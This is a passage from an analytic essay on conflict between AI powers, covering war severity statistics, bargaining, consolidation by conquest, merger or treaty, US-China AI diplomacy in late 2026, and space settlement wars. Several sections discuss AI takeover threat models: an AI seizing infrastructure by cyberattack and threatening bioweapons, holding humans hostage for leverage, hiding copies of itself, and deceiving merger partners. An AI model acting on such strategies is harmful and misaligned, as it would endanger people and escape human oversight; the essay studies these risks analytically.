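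Clifton and colleagues add that a conflict that is terrible for humans may not do much harm to the AI systems fighting it. An AI that did not care about human deaths would count only its own losses, which would leave fewer deals that both sides preferred to fighting. If it valued its rival's losses for their own sake, there might be none, though *Freeing Thucydides* considers such goals rather contrived.

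Researchers could ask current models to choose between certain and risky shares of a prize and check whether the answers stay the same as the stakes rise. This would give some evidence about the preferences that current training produces, but weaker evidence about a system that had real power and expected to keep it.

Different attitudes to risk can also make a deal easier, as Forethought points out, because the bolder party can insure the more cautious one. Suppose a cautious power and an AI each have a 50% chance of pulling ahead and taking everything. The cautious power values its chance only as much as a guaranteed 25% share, while the AI values its own as much as a guaranteed 50% share. Both would be better off agreeing that the cautious power will get 40% and the AI 60%, but they would have to agree before either knew who was winning. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements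 Under Uncertainty?* describes a future in which nobody makes such a deal early enough, one power pulls ahead, and the losers get nothing.

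## How destructive such a war could be and what it would do to humans

Losses to bystanders widen the bargaining range only if the powers care about those bystanders. Suppose two AI systems fight over computing hardware, and the war destroys 5% of it and kills a tenth of humanity. If neither system cares about people, *d* is 0.05, the same as if nobody had died.

The worst outcome for humans is extinction. Mass death short of extinction would leave survivors who might recover. If 99% of eight billion people died, the remaining 80 million could restore the population in about 460 years by growing 1% a year, provided they still had farmland and the freedom to use it. People could also survive the war but permanently lose control over their future, even if very few died.

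### What makes a war more or less severe

A power that wants to disarm its rival can stop once it has destroyed the rival's chips, factories and command systems. One that wants to coerce its rival has a reason to hurt whatever the rival values, which may be people. Eliminating a rival requires attacking the most targets, especially if the rival is an AI system with copies on civilian computers in many countries.

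Severity also depends on how long the supply of weapons lasts. Suppose a power starts with 1,000 missiles and fires 100 a day. If it makes no more, it runs out after ten days. If its factories make 90 a day, it can keep firing for 100 days and use 10,000 missiles, so the war can be ten times as destructive at the same daily rate of fire. Automated factories would make long wars easier to sustain, but they would also be obvious targets.

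The location of those targets matters as much as their number. A strike on a remote data centre might kill a few technicians, while a strike on one inside a city, or on the power station it shares with the city, could harm millions.

An AI system that needs people to run its power stations and chip factories has a reason to keep them alive, but its rival has a reason to kill them because they support the enemy's war effort. Robots that could do the same work would remove both reasons.

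### What past wars suggest about the largest ones

A few wars are far deadlier than most. The median interstate war since 1823 killed about 7,900 people in battle, whereas the Second World War killed 16.6 million (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*).

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) found that the 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 fit a pattern Lewis Fry Richardson had proposed in the 1940s. In this pattern, wars begin at random at a constant average rate, and their sizes follow a power law. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the chance that a war kills at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−0.53). Of every 100 wars that kill at least 100,000 people, about 30 would be expected to kill at least a million, and about 9 at least ten million. Under this model, there is a 43% chance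 of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in the next hundred years.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller used a higher threshold of battle deaths exceeding 1% of the world's population, or at least 70 million people. He estimated that a century with 50 wars has about a 13% chance of including one that deadly, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019).

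The average death toll of past wars can be misleading because wars vary so much in size that the record may not include the largest ones that could happen. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years and estimated that the true average death toll is at least 1.5 times the recorded average. Many of the older figures are very uncertain. For example, estimates of deaths in the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million.

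### Whether war has declined

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the long run. Large interstate wars have been rarer since the Second World War began. Clauset counts 19 wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6 years, but 5 between 1940 and 2003, or one every 13 years.

However, a constant risk of war can produce long quiet periods. When Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changed, 62% contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. The recent pattern would have to last about another hundred years to be clear evidence of a change. There have been so few large wars that his test cannot rule out a real decline, but it suggests that any change was not dramatic.

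Part of the dispute is about how to count war deaths. Pinker divides deaths by the world's population, which makes older wars larger by comparison. Clauset objects that this treats violence as if it grew in proportion to population, which would mean that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier. But deaths per person are still the right measure of the average person's risk. Cirillo and Taleb rescaled past deaths to today's population and still found no statistical evidence of a decline.

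The evidence that wars have become less frequent in recent decades is better than the evidence that a new one would stay small. *Wars are becoming less frequent* (Gleditsch and Pickering, 2014) found that interstate wars have become rarer. According to passages from Braumoeller's book in *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), apart from jumps during the world wars, the median rate of new conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. Braumoeller found no significant change in how deadly wars are once they begin.

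### How wars become large

Clauset and colleagues used yearly death counts from 1946 to 2008 and found that the largest wars became large by escalating. These wars were not unusually long and did not usually begin with intense fighting. Each additional year of war carried about a 10% risk that the fighting would become roughly twice as deadly and a 1% risk that it would become at least ten times as deadly.

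Very large civil wars tended to subside, but interstate wars did not, although the yearly data covered only 22 interstate wars. Fighting was also as likely to intensify as to subside. If wars mainly resolved disagreements about strength, fighting should subside as each side learned what the other could do. Clauset and colleagues suggest that commitment problems may explain why it often doesn't, which is a bad sign for AI powers that cannot trust each other's promises.

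It is much harder to say whether escalation could end in extinction. Taken literally, Braumoeller's power law gives each war a 3-in-10,000 chance of killing eight billion people, or about 1.5% over a century with 50 wars. Yet no war in Cirillo and Taleb's data killed more than 19% of the world's population, and other curves fit the known wars about as well but make extinction far less likely. *Can a war cause human extinction?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, models yearly war deaths as a share of world population and estimates a much smaller risk. Someone who gives the power law only a 10% chance of being right should still put the risk at about 0.15% per century, however small the other estimate is.

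### Why AI powers might not follow the pattern

Statistics on battle deaths would miss most of the harm in a war fought by machines. The dataset that Clauset and Braumoeller use includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so a war between robot armies might not appear in it. Even in the Second World War, battle deaths were less than a quarter of the 73 million deaths in Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate. *Estimating the Number of Civilian Casualties in Modern Armed Conflicts*, a review of earlier research, puts the civilian share of deaths at 15% in the First World War and more than 90% in the wars of the 1990s, though such figures depend heavily on which deaths one attributes to the war.

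AI could also speed up escalation. A human state has to raise taxes, conscript soldiers and convert factories before it can fight much harder, whereas an AI power might need only to copy software and redirect machines. Clauset and colleagues best reproduced the sizes of interstate wars by allowing intensity to change twice a year instead of once. If each change is equally likely to double or halve the intensity, a typical war will be at about four times or a quarter of its starting intensity after four changes. After 64 changes, the typical factor is 256 in either direction, unless the powers run out of weapons or targets first.

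Finally, the historical models assume that new wars will keep breaking out at the same rate. If the winner of the first war between AI powers gained permanent control, there might never be another. Past wars are a good reason to take very large wars seriously, but we cannot use them to calculate the yearly probability of a war between AI powers.

### How people could die without being anyone's target

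Data centres need electricity, and so do hospitals, water pumps and refrigerated food stores. A side that shut down its rival's grid to disable data centres could kill many people it had no wish to harm. Countries outside the war could also suffer if they depended on imported food, fuel or fertiliser.

Weapons of mass destruction might serve mainly as threats. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman describes how an AI trying to take over might seize physical infrastructure through cyberattacks and use biological weapons to threaten mutual destruction. Such a threat could work without killing anyone, but it requires a real weapon, which someone might use by mistake or in desperation.

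Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that when there are many rogue AI systems, at least one is more likely to benefit from mass death. Systems that failed to take over could also kill many people in the attempt.

Rapid industrial growth could be even more dangerous than the weapons. Enough factories and power stations could overheat the planet or destroy the ecosystems people depend on. Greenblatt thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and require it to give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

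During a war, the same delay would put a power at a far greater disadvantage. Suppose two equal AI powers each double their industry every month. If one gives up a month's growth to keep Earth habitable, its share of their combined industry falls from a half to a third. If both do so, their shares stay equal and neither loses anything important. Each might prefer to spare humanity but fail to because it could not trust its rival to slow down too.

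The powers might also seize resources people already use, such as farmland for solar panels or a city's water for cooling. A small gain like this would hardly matter to an AI with centuries to expand, but it might decide a war that lasts only a month.

### Humans as hostages

A power that cares about people can end up with a smaller share in a peace deal than one that does not. If two equal powers dispute a prize worth 1 and each expects 0.4 from fighting, a peaceful deal must give each between 0.4 and 0.6. But if the war would also kill many people, and one power minds this as much as losing 0.2 of the prize, war is worth only 0.2 to that power. It would then accept as little as 0.2, while the other still requires 0.4, so its share could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The wider range makes peace easier to reach, but the middle of the range for the power that cares has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4.

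The indifferent power could gain more by putting more people in danger. If it doubled the expected deaths by moving its data centres into crowded cities, war would be worth nothing to the humane power, which might then accept almost any terms. The indifferent power could also threaten to kill people directly.

A threat to kill hostages is not always believable, because carrying it out uses up weapons and destroys the source of leverage. The hostage-taker could make the threat believable by binding itself to act, using the same tools that make promises credible. The humane power could also bind itself never to give in. If its rival knew this in advance, the rival would have little reason to take hostages, but if the rival found out too late, people could die. Greenblatt warns that threats of this kind could lead to outcomes worse than death.

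Inspection might help a humane power prove that it keeps its promises, but it would have the drawback of revealing how much the power would give up to save lives. Building shelters, stockpiling medical supplies and placing data centres far from cities would reduce the number of people at risk without requiring anyone to pretend not to care about their lives.

### What might limit the damage

An AI power has little to gain from killing people who cannot threaten it. Its most valuable targets would be computing hardware and the command systems that control weapons, and a cyberattack might disable both without destroying any buildings. A conqueror would also want to capture chips and factories intact. If offense had a strong advantage, the war might end quickly, before either side had expanded its industry or attacked cities. These are good reasons to expect a war to start with limited aims,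 but historically a war's first year has been a poor guide to its eventual size.

Some powers may want human allies. Shulman suggests that an AI could offer technology to countries that collaborate with it, and Greenblatt notes that killing fewer people might help it keep human allies for a while. This incentive would protect allies more than other people, and only while the AI found them useful.

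An AI system that valued humans for their own sake would be a more reliable protector, and it would not need to dominate the other powers. Suppose it held a tenth of all resources and was willing to spend a thousandth of its share on human survival. That would be 100,000 times the amount needed under Greenblatt's upper estimate, which is one billionth of all resources. The system could therefore compensate every other power for sparing Earth, provided that they made the deal before a war and kept it.

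### Whether AI systems would spare humans

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that a superintelligence that didn't care about humans would destroy them. It could use the energy stored in living things, or collect all of the sun's light, which would freeze Earth. It would also have reason to stop humans from building another superintelligence that could compete with it.

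Paul Christiano replied in the comments that these gains are tiny. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and humanity would willingly spend more than that on many causes, including protecting animals and respecting gods most people do not believe in. An AI would need only a similarly slight concern to let people live. Another commenter answered Soares's point about rival superintelligences by arguing that an AI would have the resources to assign several AI police officers to every human.

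Soares accepted that an AI might care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expected it to replace humans with a version it liked better. He thought making an AI care even a little about real people was almost as hard as aligning it completely.

Greenblatt agrees that AI systems with all the power and no reason to protect humans would eventually kill everyone. The two sides disagree about whether an AI misaligned enough to take over would still have even a slight reason to keep existing humans alive. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that it would, either because training gave it some concern for people or because other civilisations would reward it for showing such concern. A reader of his notes put the chance at no more than 10–15%.

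If misaligned AI systems take over, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die on average and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. Industrial expansion accounts for most of the extinction risk in his estimate, with smaller contributions from the takeover itself and from AI systems that aim to kill people. Christiano puts the chance of billions of deaths at around 50%. Both sets of numbers are rough personal judgements.

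The dispute also depends on how long AI systems would fight each other. Christiano considered war between them the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a system that grew a few days faster could win a much larger share of the resources. Soares did not expect drawn-out fights over resources because he thought one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Human survival would then depend mainly on what that AI values. In the kind of war Christiano expected, people could die even if every AI system involved would have spared them in peacetime.

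### Survival without control

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AI systems with a minimal concern for humanity might keep it alive and treat it well indefinitely, as long as this took few resources and was safe. People could then live comfortably, but they would not regain their independence, because the AI systems would make every important decision about the future.

A war could cause people to lose control even in a country whose AI began by following orders. If enemy systems acted within minutes, a government might let its own AI choose targets, ration electricity and direct the police without waiting for human approval. Each step could be sensible on its own, but by the end of the war officials might no longer know how to run the systems they had handed over, and fear of another attack would be a reason to leave the AI in charge.

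An obedient AI would pose a different danger, because the few people who commanded it could keep their wartime powers without the support of soldiers or civil servants. Laws could make emergency powers expire automatically, but this would help only if someone outside that group could still enforce the law and people could run the power grid and armed forces without the AI.

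## How several AI powers become one order: conquest, merger and treaty

Rivalry between AI powers ends if one order comes to bind them all, a change known as consolidation. One power may defeat the rest, the powers may combine into a single actor, or they may stay separate under common rules that none of them can break. The order could control only weapons and the most dangerous AI and leave states to run their own courts and schools, so it need not be a world government. The evidence on consolidation comes from theorems about ideal bargainers and from the history of states and firms.

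### Conquest

To create a lasting order by force, a power has to destroy or seize its rivals' weapons before the rivals can retaliate, take over the chips and factories that could replace those weapons, and stop anyone from rearming. It may lose its own cities if it misses a few missile submarines, and may have to fight again if a hidden copy of an enemy AI survives. The winning side can also split, as the Allies did after 1945.

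Conquest is less attractive when policing the losers uses up more of the prize. Suppose a power is 95% likely to win, war destroys 20% of the prize, and policing uses up another 30%. Conquest is then worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 of the prize, so the power would rather keep half the prize in peace. If AI surveillance and robot police reduced the 30% to 5%, conquest would be worth 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.71, which is more than the half it could keep in peace. AI could therefore make conquest more attractive without improving anyone's odds of victory.

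A power that seems able to win may still hold back. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive attack, but the American government did neither.

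One reason is that the United States' advantage was smaller than it looked. It had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. *Colder Wars*, an essay on space warfare, lists four conditions that make a first strike tempting: the attack can come from many places at once, it is devastating, nobody can block it, and the victim cannot see it coming in time to respond. A few dozen bombs carried by propeller-driven aircraft did not fully meet any of these conditions.

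American officials also thought they had more time. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. NSC 68, a 1950 government strategy paper, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would have found an unprovoked attack abhorrent.

The nuclear monopoly is therefore weak evidence that a dominant AI power would show restraint. A power with a decisive strategic advantage would not have the military reasons for caution that the United States had. It might still hold back because its leaders, its citizens or the AI itself objected to conquest, but an AI system acting for itself would have no voters and perhaps no allies to consider.

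### Merger

Two AI systems could merge by building a successor that serves a weighted mix of their goals, handing over their resources to it and shutting down. The cryptographer Wei Dai suggested in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that AI systems may coordinate much more easily than humans because they could merge this way.

The case for a weighted mix comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose each system ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the successor does the same, and is indifferent between two prospects whenever both original systems are. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem implies that the successor's utility must be, apart from a constant,

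*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂.

If the successor also prefers whatever both systems prefer, it cannot give either of them a negative weight. The theorem does not determine the weights, so the systems have to bargain over them.

A goal's weight in the successor need not equal its share of the resources. If each system's satisfaction rises in proportion to the resources devoted to its goal, a successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 will spend everything on the goal with the larger weight, because each unit counts for more there. If each system instead values every doubling of its resources equally, the same successor will divide them 60 to 40. Two systems whose goals have no diminishing returns would therefore do better to write the shares into the agreement.

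Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose one system thinks there is an 80% chance that fusion power will soon work, and the other puts the chance at 20%. An even split gives each 50% of the resources whatever happens. Both would prefer a contract that gives the optimist 80% if fusion works and 20% if it fails, with the rest going to the pessimist. Each then expects an average share of 68% by its own estimate (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

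The AI researcher Andrew Critch proved a general version of this result in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017). If neither party could expect to do better without the other expecting to do worse, the successor must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. It must also give more weight over time to the party whose beliefs better predicted what the successor observed. With fixed weights, both parties would expect to get less than they could have.

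Shifting weights also create problems. Once fusion has failed, the optimist is left with 20% and would like to cancel the deal, but it can do so only if it still exists and has some power. A party could also gain by tampering with the data the successor uses to judge who was right. If the two systems shared their evidence before merging, they might disagree less and have less to bet on.

Each side also has to check that the successor is the one they agreed to build. They could train it in a jointly guarded facility, inspect all the code and data, and each repeat the training on their own hardware. If the training is exactly reproducible, matching weights show that nobody swapped the model, but its goals remain uncertain.

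Handing over resources a tenth at a time would limit the loss from any fraud discovered early. But a successor secretly loyal to one side could behave perfectly until the last transfer. Either side might also hide some chips and a copy of itself, so the successor would need to be strong enough to defeat whatever its makers had hidden.

Company mergers have similar features. Shareholders exchange their shares at an agreed ratio, auditors inspect the books beforehand, and courts enforce the contract. But the ratio does not determine who will run the merged company. Daimler and Chrysler announced a "merger of equals" in 1998. Two years later, Daimler's chairman told the *Financial Times* that he had always intended Chrysler to become a division, and in 2007 the company sold most of Chrysler. An AI power that was subordinated in this way after a merger would have no court to appeal to.

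States that federate have no higher court either, until they create one. The political scientist William Riker argued in *Federalism* (1964) that leaders accept a federation mainly to gain protection from a military threat or a share in expansion. Two trailing AI powers might merge for the same reason if a third was about to overtake them both.

The American constitution gives every state two senators and forbids any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent. This made the original bargain hard to change, but southern states still tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, when they feared that the faster-growing free states would dominate the union. They were able to try because they had kept their own governments and militias. AI systems that merged into a single successor and then shut down could not secede, so their union could be more durable, but any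 mistake in the successor's goals would also be harder to correct.

### Treaty

Powers that remain separate need to agree on how to divide what they might otherwise fight over. Suppose the stronger power would win a war with probability 0.7 and the weaker with probability 0.3, and war would destroy 40% of a prize worth 1. Fighting is worth 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to the stronger power and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to the weaker. Peace saves the 0.40 that war would destroy. If they split that saving equally, each gains 0.20, so the stronger power gets 0.62 and the weaker 0.38.

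This is the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It maximises the product of what the two sides gain compared with having no deal:

(*x* − 0.42)(1 − *x* − 0.18),

where *x* is the stronger power's share. The product is 0.04 at *x* = 0.62, compared with 0.034 at 0.70 and 0.026 at 0.50. Nash showed that no other rule satisfies four conditions. The rule must waste nothing, treat identical parties alike, ignore the units in which each party measures its utility, and give the same answer when the parties rule out options they would not have chosen anyway.

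With *p* as the stronger power's chance of winning and *d* as the fraction destroyed, its share is *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*/2.

| Stronger power's chance of winning | Fraction war destroys | Value of war (stronger, weaker) | Nash shares (stronger, weaker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.42, 0.18 | 0.62, 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.14, 0.06 | 0.54, 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.54, 0.06 | 0.74, 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81, 0.09 | 0.86, 0.14 |

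A more destructive war brings the shares closer together because both sides have more to lose. A more cautious power gets a smaller share. If the weaker power valued a share *y* at √*y*, as in the earlier example of attitudes to risk, its Nash share in the 0.7 and 0.4 case would fall from 0.38 to about 0.27.

The treaty then has to turn those shares into things inspectors can count, such as chips, power stations and missiles. Suppose undetected cheating would add 0.30 to a power's share, and detection would lead to war. The weaker power gets 0.38 if it complies, 0.68 if it cheats successfully and 0.18 if it is caught. Cheating is the better choice unless inspectors catch more than 60% of violations. The threshold is the same for the stronger power.

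The threat of war may not be believable, though. If the stronger power cheats and pushes its rival's share down to 0.30, the rival would still rather accept that than fight for 0.18. A series of small violations could leave the treaty with little effect. Smaller penalties might work better. Each side could place some of its data centres where the other could disable them, so that the injured party could punish a violation without starting a war. Conditional commitments could make the penalty automatic, and the powers might build a joint AI to enforce the treaty, like Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*.

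Disagreement over who disarms first can also prevent a treaty. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority and give up its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy the bombs first. Under either proposal, one side would have had to trust the other during the most dangerous stage.

The balance of power may also shift after the treaty is signed. Suppose the stronger power holds 0.62 of the prize under the treaty, and its chance of winning a war rises to 0.9. If war would still destroy 40% of the prize, fighting is worth 0.54, and even certain victory would be worth only 0.60. The stronger power may demand better terms, but it has no reason to attack if the other side refuses. If a new weapon lets it win while destroying only 10% of the prize, however, war is worth 0.81, which is more than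 it gets by keeping the treaty. Progress that makes war less destructive therefore threatens this treaty more than progress that only changes the odds of winning.

A treaty could adjust each side's share automatically as power shifts, for instance by tying it to computing capacity. That would reduce the temptation to break the treaty, but it would also reward whoever built the most chips. Fixed shares avoid this, but they give a side that grows stronger more reason to break the treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. The ships were easy to count, but Japan came to resent its smaller share and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave.

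### Lasting coexistence and the pull of history

The powers may never unite. They could stay armed, sign limited agreements and deter one another indefinitely, but only if each had defenses or a means of retaliation that its rivals could not overcome, and if none kept growing much faster than the others.

In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), Nick Bostrom proposed the singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a single world order, or singleton. As evidence, he cited the growth of political units from bands to nation states and international bodies, and technologies that make surveillance and coordination easier. The hypothesis allows for conquest, merger or treaty, because a singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It sets no deadline, so no period of coexistence between separate powers could refute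 it.

In *Unpopular Essays* (1950), Russell predicted that by the end of the century, unless something unforeseeable happened, humanity would have died out, fallen back into barbarism or united under one government with a monopoly of the major weapons. He was wrong. Leaders on both sides of the Cold War came to accept that nobody could win a nuclear war, and no state built a missile defense reliable enough to change their minds.

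Russell's failed prediction should lower confidence in similar ones. Someone in 1950 might have thought two views equally likely, one giving a 90% chance that at least one of Russell's three outcomes would happen by 2000 and the other giving 50%. After none of them happened, this person should have given the first view only about a 17% chance. A defender of Russell could answer that military technology changed less than he expected after the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile, and that AI may bring back the rapid change he feared. This is reasonable, but it is another forecast that the balance is about to break.

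The AI researcher Richard Ngo has objected that a single order may seem natural mainly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine than arrangements among many parties. This might explain why people overrate the chance of one order, though it does not show that several powers can coexist forever. The historical trend is mixed. The Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 largely self-governing states in 1648, and about seven countries now cover its territory, nearly all of them in the European Union and NATO. But the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193, largely because empires broke up.

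Much of the dispute depends on whether unification is permanent. If the powers had a 10% chance of uniting each century and could never separate again, they would have an 88% chance of uniting within 2,000 years. If a united order also had a 30% chance of breaking up each century, the world would be united only about a quarter of the time in the long run. Past empires broke up when rulers died without clear heirs, distant governors rebelled or armies changed sides. An AI that can copy itself and run its own police might avoid all three.

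The chance of uniting could also fall as defenses improve. If it were 10% in the first century and halved in each later one, the total chance would never exceed about 19%. Several powers that reached technological maturity with strong defenses might therefore remain separate permanently.

### American and Chinese diplomacy in late 2026

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI but had not announced any limit on developing it. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The two governments' statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater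 Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

Such a channel could help a government explain, before the other side retaliates, that an AI acted without its orders. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

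Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes an interview in which he referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to "major" operations.

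The difference matters because under the narrower version an AI could still choose targets in smaller operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be hard because an outsider could not easily tell whether an officer had weighed an AI's advice or simply approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations.

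Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. The text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and does not mention AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) called it symbolic and noted that it contained no arms-control commitments.

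Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Trump told the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which seems to rule out a treaty with an international enforcer. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, rejected joint rule by the great powers, and in TASS's *Chinese diplomat hails trilateral summit as major step toward new model* he describes the goal as peaceful coexistence. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

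## War over the settlement of space

Powers that expand beyond Earth could come into conflict in two situations. While most stars are unclaimed, they would compete to reach them first and may try to stop each other from launching. After they have settled, one may try to seize what another already holds. Nobody has experience of either situation, so predictions about the race rely mainly on economic models, and predictions about the later wars rely mainly on calculations from known physics.

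### The race for unclaimed resources

Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so industry in space would have enormous room to grow. Carl Shulman's blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2018), suggests that a robotic economy in the Solar System could keep doubling its equipment, each time within months, until it ran short of resources. If two powers each double in size every three months and one starts a year earlier, the leader stays 16 times as large as its rival and holds 94% of the resources when nothing is left to claim. If they doubled every three years, the same lead would give it only 56%.

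Which power reaches a star first depends on speed as well as launch date. Suppose the leader sends a probe to a star ten light-years away at 90% of the speed of light. It arrives after 11.1 years. A rival that launches a year later can still get there first by travelling faster than 98.9% of the speed of light, which takes about 4.5 times as much energy for the same probe. A rival more than 1.1 years behind cannot arrive first at any speed. But if the star is 1,000 light-years away, a rival that launches a year later needs less than 1% more energy. A small lead therefore secures nearby stars, but it secures distant ones only if the leader already travels about as fast as technology allows.

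The leader may also gain by waiting. If its economy doubles every three months, in a year it will have 16 times as much energy available, more than enough for a later probe to overtake one launched today. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes two cases in which settlers should not launch until growth at home slows down.

In his model, probes called "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, build up industry and launch more seeds. The first seed to land keeps the oasis, because he sees no way to enforce property rights against settlers travelling at such speeds. Let *N* be the number of seeds a colony launches and *A* the number that must leave for one to arrive safely. Each colony then founds *N*/*A* new ones on average. Settlers who leave sooner or fly faster launch fewer seeds or lose more of them on the way, but as long as *N*/*A* is above 1, they can give up some growth to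 get ahead. Competition therefore drives *N*/*A* down to 1 at the frontier, where on average only one of a colony's seeds survives to found another.

In an example with invented numbers, patient settlers stay at each oasis for 100 years, then send 1,000 seeds 50 light-years at 0.5c, and 100 arrive. Hasty settlers stay for 20 years, then send 100 seeds the same distance at 0.8c, and one arrives. After 10,000 years, the hasty settlers' frontier is about 6,100 light-years from home and the patient settlers' frontier is 2,500. The hasty settlers have claimed everything in between, despite losing 99% of their seeds.

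This waste involves no fighting, since Hanson leaves out differences in how hard oases are to defend. It arises only if colonies choose their own strategies and the race lasts long enough for the fastest strategy to take over the frontier. Hanson (2008) adds that we can predict what settlers will be like a million years from now only if their technology has reached hard physical limits long before then.

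A second post on Shulman's blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), argues that settlers who want to create happy lives need not lose much to "Locusts" who want only to expand. The settlers could expand at full speed and build the happy lives behind the frontier, where a colony can spend its resources on anything it likes once its probes have left. At the frontier, they would still have to burn as many resources as the Locusts. A treaty that divided up the destinations beforehand could save those resources, if the parties could stop a cheater's probe before it left.

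### Whether industry in space would give one power control

A power with enough industry in space might be able to defeat everyone on Earth. It could aim a giant laser at its rivals or steer an asteroid towards them. Defenders who stayed on Earth would have to withstand weapons built from all the resources they had left unused in space. Governments might create this weakness by not authorizing their defensive AI to settle space, because a hostile AI that escaped there would not be restricted in the same way.

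The attacker would be vulnerable too, especially at first. A large, thin mirror or laser array is easy to damage, and a small projectile costing a tiny fraction as much might wreck it. Nautilus' *What military theory tells us about future space warfare* notes that a large enough hole in a colony's dome could kill thousands. It also cites Ian Crawford and Stephen Baxter's warning that Earth's strong gravity would speed up any meteor launched at the planet. The article concludes that every side would lose more than it gained from war in space, and compares this to mutually assured destruction. Robotic factories would not need domes, so this mutual vulnerability might not last.

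A reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that space would give one actor permanent dominance, because radiation damages equipment and power is hard to transmit between planets. These difficulties would slow a leader, but they would also slow anyone trying to catch up.

A power could plausibly gain an advantage from industry in space, but building it would take time. Even industry that doubled every three months would take two and a half years to grow about a thousandfold, and rival powers could watch it happen. Their best chance to stop it would be early, while it still depended on launch sites and chip factories on Earth. The prospect of dominance from space is therefore another reason for preventive attack.

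### Beams, projectiles and invasion fleets

The most detailed argument about war between settled galaxies is an analysis that Millidge published in 2025 and the podcaster Rob Wiblin retold in 2026. Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. Each side controls the energy of its whole galaxy and has reached technological maturity, and nothing can travel faster than light.

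Laser arrays around many stars could fire at one point in an enemy galaxy. The target would get no warning, because nothing can travel faster than the light itself. Millidge estimates the combined power at 10^35 watts, about the output of 260 million Suns, and says it would vaporise Earth in ten microseconds. Wiblin says "a few microseconds". Both times are too short, because pulling an Earth-mass planet apart takes about 2 × 10^32 joules, which the lasers would deliver in about two milliseconds.

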